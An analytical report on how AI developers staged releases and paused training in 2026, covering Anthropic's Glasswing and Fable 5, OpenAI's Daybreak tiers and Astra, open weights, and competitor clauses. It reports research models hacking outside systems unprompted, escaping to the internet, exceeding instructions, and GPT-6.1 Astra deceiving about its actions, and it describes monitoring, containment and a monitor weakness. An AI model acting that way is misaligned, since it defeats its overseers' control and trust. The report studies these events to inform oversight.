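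Its figures for open-source software are more informative. Anthropic ran the model on more than 1,000 projects, and it rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical. Anthropic and six outside security firms had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) were as severe as the model had estimated.

Fixing the flaws went much more slowly, and a head start helps defenders much less if the flaws they find stay unfixed. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 (14%). Some patches were probably missing from the count, and many of the reports were recent. But maintainers, many of them volunteers, were already struggling with large numbers of poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average.

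### The end of the restriction

Anthropic wrote on 22 May that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough for a general release. On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organisations, and repeated that it had not yet developed the necessary safeguards. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public and said the safeguards were "robust enough for a general release".

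Anthropic ended the restriction and released Fable 5 because it had become more confident in the guardrails, the company's Dianne Na Penn told Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. If the filters detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Anthropic made the filters overcautious, blocking most biology and chemistry requests rather than waiting until it could tell which ones were dangerous. Even so, the filters intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

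The published evidence for the safeguards was fairly strong. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak (a method that defeats the safeguards across many different requests) and found none. In an outside partner's tests, Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-message cyber requests. However, the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test. Anthropic conceded that it probably couldn't prevent universal jailbreaks altogether, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch people using them.

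The week between the last two announcements is harder to explain. Safeguards like these take longer than that to build and test, so Anthropic was presumably close to finishing them when it wrote that it had yet to develop them. Perhaps the final tests went well, or perhaps the company lowered its standard. Outsiders can't tell which, because Anthropic hadn't published the standard the safeguards had to meet. Just over a week before the release, the company had also filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. The filing gave it a reason to want its best model on sale, but may not have influenced the decision.

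Amodei later listed the delay among the decisions that had hurt Anthropic commercially, writing, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." This is plausible, but Anthropic gave up less than the full four months. It would have needed some of that time for testing anyway, and OpenAI had taken about seven months to release GPT-4 after training it. Fable 5 came out only nine weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It was also a new model, about as capable as the Preview or slightly better and less than half the price, so Anthropic was improving its product while the public waited.

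### OpenAI's tiers for GPT-5.6 and Astra

OpenAI offered three levels of cyber access for GPT-5.5: ordinary use, more permissive use for verified defenders, and a specialised model for authorised attacks on a customer's own systems. It first released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the US government's request. On 10 August it divided Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers everyday defensive work with general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red adds specialised models for advanced work, such as checking whether an attacker could exploit a flaw.

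In tests, the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95% of advanced cybersecurity requests, compared with 2% for GPT-5.6 Sol under Daybreak Blue and 1.5% for ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Blue had more effect on less advanced tasks, raising the share of requests for a demonstration attack that GPT-5.6 Sol completed from 5% to 90%. Defenders use these attacks to decide which flaws to fix first.

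OpenAI planned an extra stage for Astra, in which a small group of alpha testers would get the advanced cyber abilities before OpenAI extended them through Daybreak Blue. The testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations. On 3 September, OpenAI opened Astra to a limited set of Daybreak organisations with the full safeguards on, and promised it to paying subscribers and software developers "in the coming days".

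Almost three months later, OpenAI had only partly carried out the plan for Blue. The table summarises the access rules on OpenAI's help page at the end of November.

| Model | Ordinary account | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
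| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

A defender with Blue approval alone therefore still got the same Astra as everyone else. OpenAI had tested a more permissive arrangement, in which Astra under Blue completed 92% of requests for demonstration attacks, compared with 2.4% under standard safeguards. It then limited that arrangement to Blue users in organisations that had passed the stricter review, and with the newer GPT-6.2 Astra it removed even that exception. This is one of the better signs that the staging is real, because OpenAI moved more slowly than it had led customers to expect, despite wanting to sell to them.

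Anthropic and OpenAI took different risks at the first stage. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public entirely, so it did not have to rely on filters it did not yet trust. OpenAI gave the public access to Astra soon after launch and withheld only some of its abilities, which is much better for customers with no interest in hacking. But if OpenAI's filters fail, any subscriber could use abilities that the company rates Critical. Anthropic accepted the same kind of risk when it released Fable 5.

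### Why open weights cannot be staged

All of these arrangements depend on the developer running the model. Amazon gave up that control over its Ergo model when it published the weights on 1 December 2026. The French company Mistral had done the same with its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October. If Amazon found a dangerous flaw in Ergo, it could publish a corrected version, but it couldn't make anyone delete the old one.

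Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can still offer the model through its own servers for a few months or release smaller versions, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. It could also give the weights to a few vetted organisations, but a single leak would make them public. After publication, the developer learns less because it can't see what people ask the model to do. This undermines much of the case for iterative deployment, which depends on noticing mistakes and correcting them.

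The safety of an open-weight model therefore has to come mainly from what the model cannot do. The Rundown AI reported that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85% for Claude Opus 5.5. That gap makes an irreversible release easier to defend, though a coding test is little evidence of what a model can do in biology. Amazon presented Ergo as an American alternative to Chinese open models, which is an argument about competition rather than risk.

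A determined user could defeat almost any safeguard on downloadable weights, so Amazon's promise to safeguard any model past its thresholds should in practice rule out publishing such a model's weights. As of December 2025, Mistral had no framework containing such a promise. Its Large 4 needs expensive hardware, which keeps it off home computers, but criminals and governments can rent or buy that hardware.

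### How long the head start lasts

A staged release helps only if defenders can use the time before someone else offers the same ability with fewer restrictions. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027.

The first rivals came sooner than forecast. OpenAI had Astra, with its Critical-level cyber abilities, by the beginning of September. In October Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had such a model and six months after the Glasswing partners got access. The forecast allowed too much time in the area that Glasswing was meant to protect, although two rivals are not "many" and GLM-5.3 came close in only that one area.

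The security industry normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it, so partners could complete at least one full round of finding and fixing in the six months before October. But Anthropic released Fable 5 nine weeks after Glasswing began, when even a flaw that a partner reported on the first day would still have been within its 90 days. Fable's filters therefore had to protect software that its owners had not yet had time to repair.

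Amodei defends this approach by arguing that a careful company has to stay at the frontier to influence the others. OpenAI later adopted a similar system of restricted access, which gives his argument some support. But how long Anthropic can safely delay a release also depends on the least careful company close behind it, and Anthropic can't control that company.

### Whether restricted access favours large firms

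The first beneficiaries of Glasswing were some of the world's richest technology companies. This makes sense because a flaw in Microsoft's or Apple's software affects people everywhere, and a patch from either company protects customers who never had access to the model. Anthropic also chose sensibly in June if the measure is how many people a major attack could affect, which it estimated at more than 100 million for most of the partners it added.

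The programme could not reach most of the organisations that needed help. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. With the June expansion, the programme had about 200 partners, which is at most 0.2% of that number, even if it is taken to be only 100,000. A small hospital benefits from patches to the software it buys, but it does not get a model that can inspect its own badly configured network.

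Early access can also become a commercial advantage. OpenAI lets approved partners, including Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, build its cyber models into the products and services they sell. This spreads protection more widely than vetting every customer would, but a new security company without approval must compete with firms that already have the best model. Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue but not Daybreak Red. OpenAI does say that buying its products doesn't guarantee access.

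The developers gain influence too. ITPro suggested that Anthropic's alliance with many large companies could strengthen its position in its dispute with the US Department of Defense, which had designated it a supply chain risk. A developer that chooses who can defend themselves first gains a power that regulators would normally want to supervise. Publishing its admission criteria and the number of applicants it rejects would be a modest start.

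### Caution or marketing

A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also advertising how powerful the model is. Fortune reported that OpenAI considered sales of defensive cybersecurity a critical source of revenue. Companies can also release models in stages because they are short of computing power, as well as out of concern about safety. OpenAI told Forlini that GPT-6 Astra's limited start would also give it time to add capacity, because Astra was "a very large model" (*OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, 2026). Anthropic explicitly cited capacity when it staged Fable 5 for subscribers, including it in their plans for two weeks and then charging separately for it.

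Some of the restrictions are hard to explain as marketing. Blocking most biology questions in Fable 5 annoyed paying scientists, and Amodei said rivals used Anthropic's strict biology safeguards as a selling point against it. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that Astra's slow rollout frustrated users enough that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised. If capacity had been the only problem, OpenAI could have limited how much each customer used Astra without restricting what they used it for.

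Both companies were probably worried about misuse and also found that a limited release suited them. Mixed motives do little harm when safety and business interests both favor a limited release, as they did when demand exceeded the supply of chips. Putting safety first is harder when a company has spare computing capacity, a rival has just launched a model, and the safeguards are nearly good enough. A developer could prepare for that situation by publishing, before the first stage begins, the test results and minimum patching time it will require before starting the second.

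## Pausing training or withholding a model

A staged release controls who outside the company can use a model, but it doesn't restrict use inside the company, where staff may already be using the model to write code, test software and help build its successor. To limit the risks of internal use, a developer has to restrict that use, pause training or give up on the model. OpenAI and Anthropic each took some of these steps in the second half of 2026, mostly by their leaders' choice and only partly because a framework required it.

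### Harm before release

A promise that applies only at release would not have covered OpenAI's July incident, which happened entirely before release, or one that Meta disclosed in early August. OpenAI's models targeted Hugging Face without being instructed to, while the company was running them with reduced safeguards to measure their full cyber abilities. OpenAI later acknowledged that they had also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure. In Meta's case, a model still in development hacked another organisation's system. It got onto the internet because an independent testing company had made a configuration mistake, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on US Rep. Lieu's website.

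A model in development can be more dangerous than the version customers get. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that such models may not have finished their safety and alignment training. In addition, misuse filters and account bans target customers, so they offer little protection when a research model acts on its own.

The other risk, which Anthropic's automated-research threshold is meant to address, is that a model speeds up AI research. Withholding the model from the public doesn't slow that research down, and could even speed it up slightly by freeing computing power that customers would have used.

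"Pause" can mean that a company postpones pre-training, halts reinforcement learning, stops its staff from using a model, or just doesn't sell it.

| Company and date (2026) | What it stopped or delayed | For how long | What went on meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for deployment | Two weeks | Other research and product launches |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Smaller runs to test behaviour and safeguards |
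| OpenAI, late September | Training of its most advanced models | Until 1 October | Attacks by its own AI agents on the training environment |
| OpenAI, 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Not released by the end of November | Sales of GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic, 30 November | Pre-training of its next model, and general releases | Pre-training until January | Sales of existing models |

### OpenAI's summer pause

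Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way of executing code "fairly quickly" and then reviewed the remaining jobs one at a time. During the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, it attacked its own research environments to find weaknesses and extended its monitoring. It paused the largest run for longer because it wanted more evidence that the models were behaving as intended, but it did not say how much evidence would be enough.

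OpenAI said it slowed down because of the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence that Astra might have Critical cyber abilities. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). This was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its AI development over safety, and the rest of the company kept working.

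The monitoring will probably outlast everything else OpenAI did that summer. Before July, the company concentrated its monitoring on internal coding agents and frontier reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest work, and did not cover every job in which a model used tools. The new system checks a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) the model produces, and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which look for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI requires this for all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for Astra whenever it uses tools.

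OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output. If a job needs 1,000 chips to run the model, the monitors need the equivalent of about 200 more. A two-week pause takes up about 4% of a year, whereas the monitoring continues for as long as OpenAI trains models this way. The monitoring may therefore slow the company more than the pause did.

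It is unclear whether the Preparedness Framework required any of this. Fortune reported that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached Critical, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also described the Astra slowdown as required by the framework. That requirement explains the restrictions on Astra, some of which were still delaying a significant number of research jobs on 18 August. But OpenAI did not confirm the Critical rating until 1 September, and in the meantime it allowed Astra training that met its stricter security rules. The two-week pause was broader, covering the newest models meant for deployment. OpenAI's leaders seem to have chosen that pause themselves, since the framework is triggered by capability levels rather than by incidents.

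Some critics thought the framework should have applied earlier. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) in July that on "a plain reading" the models in the Hugging Face incident had already reached Critical, because they had worked independently over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about this, but said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers, overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee, and would publish a technical report.

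Johnson's reading is plausible, though one successful attack doesn't show that a model could break into "many" well-defended systems, as the threshold requires. Under the framework, OpenAI decides whether an escape is evidence of Critical ability, and a company in the middle of a training run has a reason to decide that it isn't.

### The second pause

OpenAI had to pause training again about four weeks after it lifted the hold on its largest run. In September, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models. It had also just disclosed that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over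 security concerns*, Associated Press, 2026).

This time OpenAI announced the pause while it was happening and said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. They also found a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and its maintainers have since released corrected versions.

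Training resumed on 1 October, at most about a week and a half after it had stopped. OpenAI announced this on 23 October. Until then, anyone relying on the September announcement could reasonably have believed that training was still paused.

The second pause suggests that the first, which lasted two weeks, was too short, or that OpenAI set its condition for restarting too low. In August, OpenAI had described new controls that should prevent one compromised job or service from giving a model unauthorised internet access. It was still introducing them, and no company can find every mistake in a large computer system. But OpenAI had restarted its largest run before its containment was good enough to keep a research model off the internet.

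### Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September, after a report in the *Wall Street Journal*, it confirmed that it would not. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had two problems. It went beyond its assigned tasks by using outside tools and services without asking permission, and it was more deceptive, apparently hiding what it had or hadn't done. Jain told reporters that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. A model that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle is more useful, but it can also act without authorisation, because some obstacles are restrictions that somebody put there deliberately.

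News reports differed on how final the decision was. Beaumont called it a delay, while Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, wrote that OpenAI had scrapped the release. Gangwar noted that OpenAI could still launch the model later. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, and its access rules at the end of that month did not mention GPT-6.1, so the release now appears to have been cancelled rather than delayed.

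OpenAI also said it would use the same base model for further research, according to *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception* (Davis, 2026), a short note on the *Journal*'s report. GPT-6.2 may therefore be a retrained version of the model that failed. That would be a good outcome if the retraining fixed the problem, since reinforcement learning can change a model's behaviour a great deal without a new pre-training run.

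No published threshold clearly required the cancellation. The Preparedness Framework has no High or Critical level for deception or for exceeding instructions. It does require adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases a model with Critical cyber abilities, and GPT-6.1 probably had such abilities because it was an improved version of a model that had them. OpenAI could have cited that requirement to justify the decision, but in the statements the press quoted, Jain referred to the company's "extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment". Outsiders don't know what that bar is, so they can't tell how far GPT-6.1 fell short of it or whether OpenAI judged GPT-6.2 by the same standard.

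Still, this is some of the best evidence that a developer will give up a product for safety reasons. OpenAI was holding its annual developer conference the next day and could have announced the model there. AI executives were also due at the White House that day, so OpenAI may have wanted to look responsible, but it could have done that with a smaller sacrifice than dropping a major upgrade to its best model.

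The cancellation kept customers from using the model, but it is less clear whether OpenAI's own engineers could still use it. This matters because a model that deceives people about its actions is at least as worrying when its users are the engineers building the next model. Jain said OpenAI wanted its development to be safe both internally and after release.

### Anthropic's delay

In August, Anthropic said it did not need to follow OpenAI's example. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic believed its guardrails prevented the kinds of misaligned behaviour that might require such a pause. However, Anthropic's models had by then been involved in security incidents.

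On 30 November, Anthropic announced a delay of its own. It moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, paused general releases and reassigned more than 100 technical staff. Press accounts differ on what exactly it paused, but the postponed run had not begun. Postponing pre-training does not in itself stop a company from continuing reinforcement learning on existing models or using those models to do research. A slowdown would most need to cover these activities, because Anthropic's research threshold is about AI accelerating AI research.

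Anthropic's framework did not require the delay, even though the company had told investors 20 days earlier that it had met its automated-research threshold. In February, Anthropic had weakened an earlier promise to pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Amodei describes Anthropic's actions as voluntary first steps towards the rules he wants governments to adopt, and hopes to formalise them over time. Anthropic was therefore acting on a proposed law that was stricter than its own policy.

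The delay has two advantages over OpenAI's pauses. No incident forced it, so Anthropic could plan how staff would use the time, and outsiders can at least check the January date. However, a date is a poor condition for restarting. If Anthropic begins pre-training in January only because the date has arrived, it will have lost time without establishing that anything is safer.

The release pause may also matter less than it seems to. Anthropic published the system cards for Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 ten weeks apart, on 1 September and 9 November. At that pace, its next major model would have been due in mid-January. If the pause ends around then, customers may hardly notice it. A delay in pre-training should matter more, because it pushes back a whole generation of models.

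### Safety cases for training runs

On 28 September, the day it cancelled GPT-6.1, OpenAI published guidelines on what its staff should establish before starting or continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run. The guidelines extend the safety case from releases to training. This is a substantial change because staff can't test the finished system before a training run, as they can before a release. They have to make the safety case for a model that doesn't exist yet and will change every day during training.

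OpenAI's answer is to cover the training process as well as the model. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a detailed summary for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, lists three parts:

- **Alignment training.** Staff check the training data and the automatic graders so that the model doesn't learn to win high scores by cheating. They also track whether it recognises tests and adjusts its behaviour.
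- **Containment.** They isolate the model in several layers, keep attacking those layers to find weaknesses, and store tamper-proof records of what AI agents do in training, testing and internal use.
- **Monitoring.** They set a deadline for responding to each high-priority alert. If nobody acknowledges the alert in time, training pauses automatically.

Containment and monitoring are the most useful parts when nobody can predict what the model will become, because they can work even if the alignment training fails. The automatic pause is also an improvement on OpenAI's process in August. OpenAI then aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors finding something, and staff had another 30 minutes to show it was a false alarm before they were expected to pause the activity, so a model could have carried on for about an hour. Under the new guidelines, training stops if people do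 nothing, which is useful at night, when staff may be slow to respond.

Someone from another team then checks the safety case for flaws, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissent report. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and each can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the safety case, OpenAI should immediately begin pausing all affected training.

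The reviewers' powers under the guidelines are stronger than those of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which can only advise on a release. The head of safety alone can stop a training run. But all the reviewers work for OpenAI, and some are responsible for research that a veto would delay. OpenAI tries to counter this by making the senior leader of each run answerable for its safety case, which counts in their performance review.

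Under the guidelines, staff should also respond to a serious incident by running experiments to find out how training produced the behaviour, telling affected outsiders as soon as possible and publishing their conclusions once the investigation is over. These steps are promising, but OpenAI calls the guidelines "initial guidelines" and was still putting them into practice internally when it published them. The company has not said it will publish the safety cases, so outsiders would learn most about the runs that went wrong.

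### Promises about internal use

In November, OpenAI described its safeguards at each stage of a model's development and use. During research, it relies mainly on containment. Once staff begin using the model for ordinary work, OpenAI has to loosen containment because the model would be of little use without access to the company's code. It therefore monitors the model closely and tests its alignment. After release, OpenAI also has to protect against misuse by large numbers of people outside the company.

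OpenAI's training jobs also stop automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞. This matters because the company's 35-second limit for stopping research jobs starts only when somebody gives the order, and people may take much longer to notice a problem.

The legal compliance document OpenAI published in May applies to models the company has released and only "in some cases" to internal use, specifically to the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". The September guidelines and the November account go much further, but the company can change both more easily than it can change its framework.

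Other developers have promised less about this stage, or have promised different things.

| Developer | Training | Internal use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safeguards during development for Critical models; written safety case before frontier reinforcement learning, under the September guidelines | Safety review first; safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use of models rated High in cybersecurity |
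| Anthropic | Records of all critical AI development, as part of its plan for automated research | Risk Reports cover the more dangerous internal models |
| Google DeepMind | No misuse test while the weights are secure | Safety-case review for large deployments of models with advanced research abilities |
| Meta (2025) | Stops development if the model would uniquely enable a catastrophe | No separate threshold for internal use |
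| Amazon (2025) | No separate threshold for training | Promises not to deploy a model past a threshold without suitable safeguards |

Google DeepMind's approach is the most logical in principle, because it identifies the models that could accelerate research and reviews them before large-scale internal use. Anthropic's reports cover more kinds of risk, but staff may have been using a model for months before the next report describes it. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes a commitment by Anthropic to develop "an affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals to acceptable levels. Anthropic now promises only to report on those risks.

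Meta's promise to stop development, which sounds the toughest, would not have required Meta to stop after the August incident if another company's model could have carried out the same attack.

### Do short pauses help?

The most common complaint about these pauses is that the company decides when they start, how long they last and when the problem counts as fixed. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign about OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company, criticised the decisions around the Hugging Face incident, including how quickly OpenAI resumed training and testing the same models after only partial repairs. It argued that OpenAI's nonprofit must answer for these decisions, because state attorneys general secured commitments on such safety decisions when they allowed the restructuring.

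The pauses were also short compared with the speed of progress. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, effective computing grows ninefold. At that rate, a developer that stopped all progress for two weeks would forgo growth of about 9% (9^(2/52) ≈ 1.09). At the doubled rate, 81-fold a year, it would forgo about 18%. A complete two-month stop at the doubled rate would forgo roughly a doubling of effective computing (81^(2/12) ≈ 2.1). But neither company stopped everything. Axios wrote in August, after describing the precautions at OpenAI and Anthropic, that "neither is stopping". The true figures are therefore smaller.

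I find complaints about the length of a pause less convincing than complaints about control. Ten days can be long enough if staff find and repair the flaw, but even six months achieves little if nobody knows what they are waiting for. Although OpenAI's September pause produced repairs, outsiders had to take the company's word for them. On 22 October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents keep hundreds of actions hidden from monitoring. According to Reuters, OpenAI said it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

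OpenAI replies that the new security rules imposed "great cost and delays" on its frontier research. That seems true, given the monitoring overhead and the jobs still waiting in mid-August. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for "extreme caution" about AI that improves itself. The company says it will push for international methods for deciding when development should slow or stop, even if that holds back its own models.

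Amodei defends a limited delay by arguing that a general pause would be neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, and that companies can build it safely if they go slowly enough at the most dangerous stage. This is a coherent reason to prefer slowing down to stopping completely. It doesn't show that two months is the right length, since it would justify a delay of two weeks or a year about equally well.

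Both companies could address much of the criticism by publishing the condition for restarting when they announce a pause, and letting an outside evaluator confirm that they have met it. OpenAI has proposed something similar for the whole industry, with agreed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities and a safety check before developers go beyond each one. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI has not yet proposed a threshold or said what a developer would have to do to pass. OpenAI says its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026).

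## How commitments change when competitors press ahead

A developer that pauses on its own bears all the losses, which may include customers who switch to its rivals, while those rivals share in any safety gained. Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks both address this with competitor clauses, which make each company's duties depend on what rival developers do. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to pause even if its rivals did not.

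### A game between two developers

Suppose two companies must each choose whether to pause, and neither knows what the other will do. The table gives the value of each outcome to the company making the choice. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Company pauses** | 4 | 0 |
| **Company continues** | 3 | 2 |

Both companies do best if both pause, which gives each a payoff of 4. If only one pauses, it gets the worst payoff, 0, because it falls behind and its rival builds the dangerous model anyway. The rival gets 3. If both continue, each gets 2. If the rival pauses with probability p, pausing has an average payoff of 4p and continuing has an average payoff of 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Pausing is therefore better only if p is above two thirds. Two companies that each think the other is 60% likely to pause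 will both continue, and each will get 2 instead of 4.

In this version, a company will pause if it is confident enough that its rival will too. But suppose continuing alone is worth 5, perhaps because the winner takes most of the market. Continuing is then worth 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p for any possible p, so pausing is never best. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used that name for the companies' position. Trust doesn't solve it, so something has to change the payoffs, such as a penalty for continuing.

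The difference between 0 and 2 also matters, and much of the argument about Anthropic depends on it. Anthropic argues that pausing alone would leave the world less safe than if it had stayed in the race. Someone who expects a race to end in catastrophe whoever wins would put 0 in both right-hand boxes. With the original 3 for continuing alone, pausing would then be worth 4p and continuing 3p, so pausing would be better if there were any chance of the rival pausing too.

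Adding rivals makes pausing harder to justify. If each of four rivals is independently 90% likely to pause, the chance that all four do is about 66% (0.9⁴). Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman reached a similar conclusion in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), a formal model in which each team decides how much safety to give up for speed. Extra teams and greater hostility between them can both make a disaster more likely, especially if cutting safety helps a team win more than skill does. The danger also grows as the teams learn more about each other's capabilities. This is a problem for system cards, which show rivals how far ahead a developer is. A company deciding whether to pause needs to know whether its rivals will too, which it can't learn from their benchmark scores.

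### Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures lagged behind its models. The only exception concerning competitors was for an "extreme emergency". The policy's example, according to GovAI, was a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI could help with defence.

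In October 2024, Anthropic retained its promise to pause but greatly widened the exception. It could now lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the risk. If it lowered them, it would acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own systems, and press the US government to regulate. The exception was in a footnote, and GovAI notes that Anthropic did not correct the many people who thought the promise was binding.

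In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for its next safety level by the time it had models at the current one. It argued, correctly, that dangerous abilities don't naturally arrive in neat groups. But Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had cited a commitment of this kind when he told a critic that the conditions for a pause were very clear.

Two months later, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that applied to Claude Opus 4, eight days before releasing the model. Anthropic did not mention competitors when it gave its reasons, but nobody outside the company knows whether it could have met the earlier standard in time.

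Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place, but it turned the much stronger security it had expected to need later into a recommendation for the whole industry. In April, it added that it might still pause in cases the policy didn't cover.

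GovAI's analysis identifies a less obvious change that may matter more. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could weaken them if its rivals were careless. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if its rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. Companies know little about each other's safeguards, and when the evidence is unclear, Anthropic now keeps the weaker protections instead of the stronger ones it would have kept under the old policy.

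### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that a careful developer that stopped alone would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic conceded in the February policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", and it kept that sentence in July, so it gave up the promise because it predicted the situation would arise.

Anthropic also reported that the thresholds had failed to persuade others. It had hoped that when a model crossed one, the evidence would help convince governments and competitors to act. Its models passed the quick biology tests, but this did not prove that they were dangerous, and even a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. By the time such trials finish, more powerful models are available. Meanwhile, the US government had shifted its priorities towards competitiveness and growth.

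The most convincing reason is that Anthropic may have been unable to keep the promise. RAND's highest security level is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND considers this level "currently not possible" and thinks reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future standards loosely enough to meet them, but thought this would go against the purpose of the policy. It had already met a demanding standard alone and at reasonable cost when it built its weapons filters, so it had some basis for judging which promises were realistic.

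The promise also gave staff a reason to avoid bad news, since finding that a model had crossed a high threshold might mean stopping the company. According to GovAI, Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has explained Anthropic's reasoning in detail. His 2024 Carnegie primer on if-then commitments had already suggested that developers include an escape clause in case a less careful rival came close to overtaking them, but in 2026 Anthropic stopped treating this case as an exception.

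### What Anthropic still owes in December 2026

An appendix to version 3.4 lists three situations in which competitors' behaviour gives Anthropic extra duties. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its automated-research threshold.

| Situation | Anthropic's duty | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it has a significant lead | Probably doesn't apply |
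| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and delay as needed until it does | Doesn't apply on public evidence |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying | May apply |

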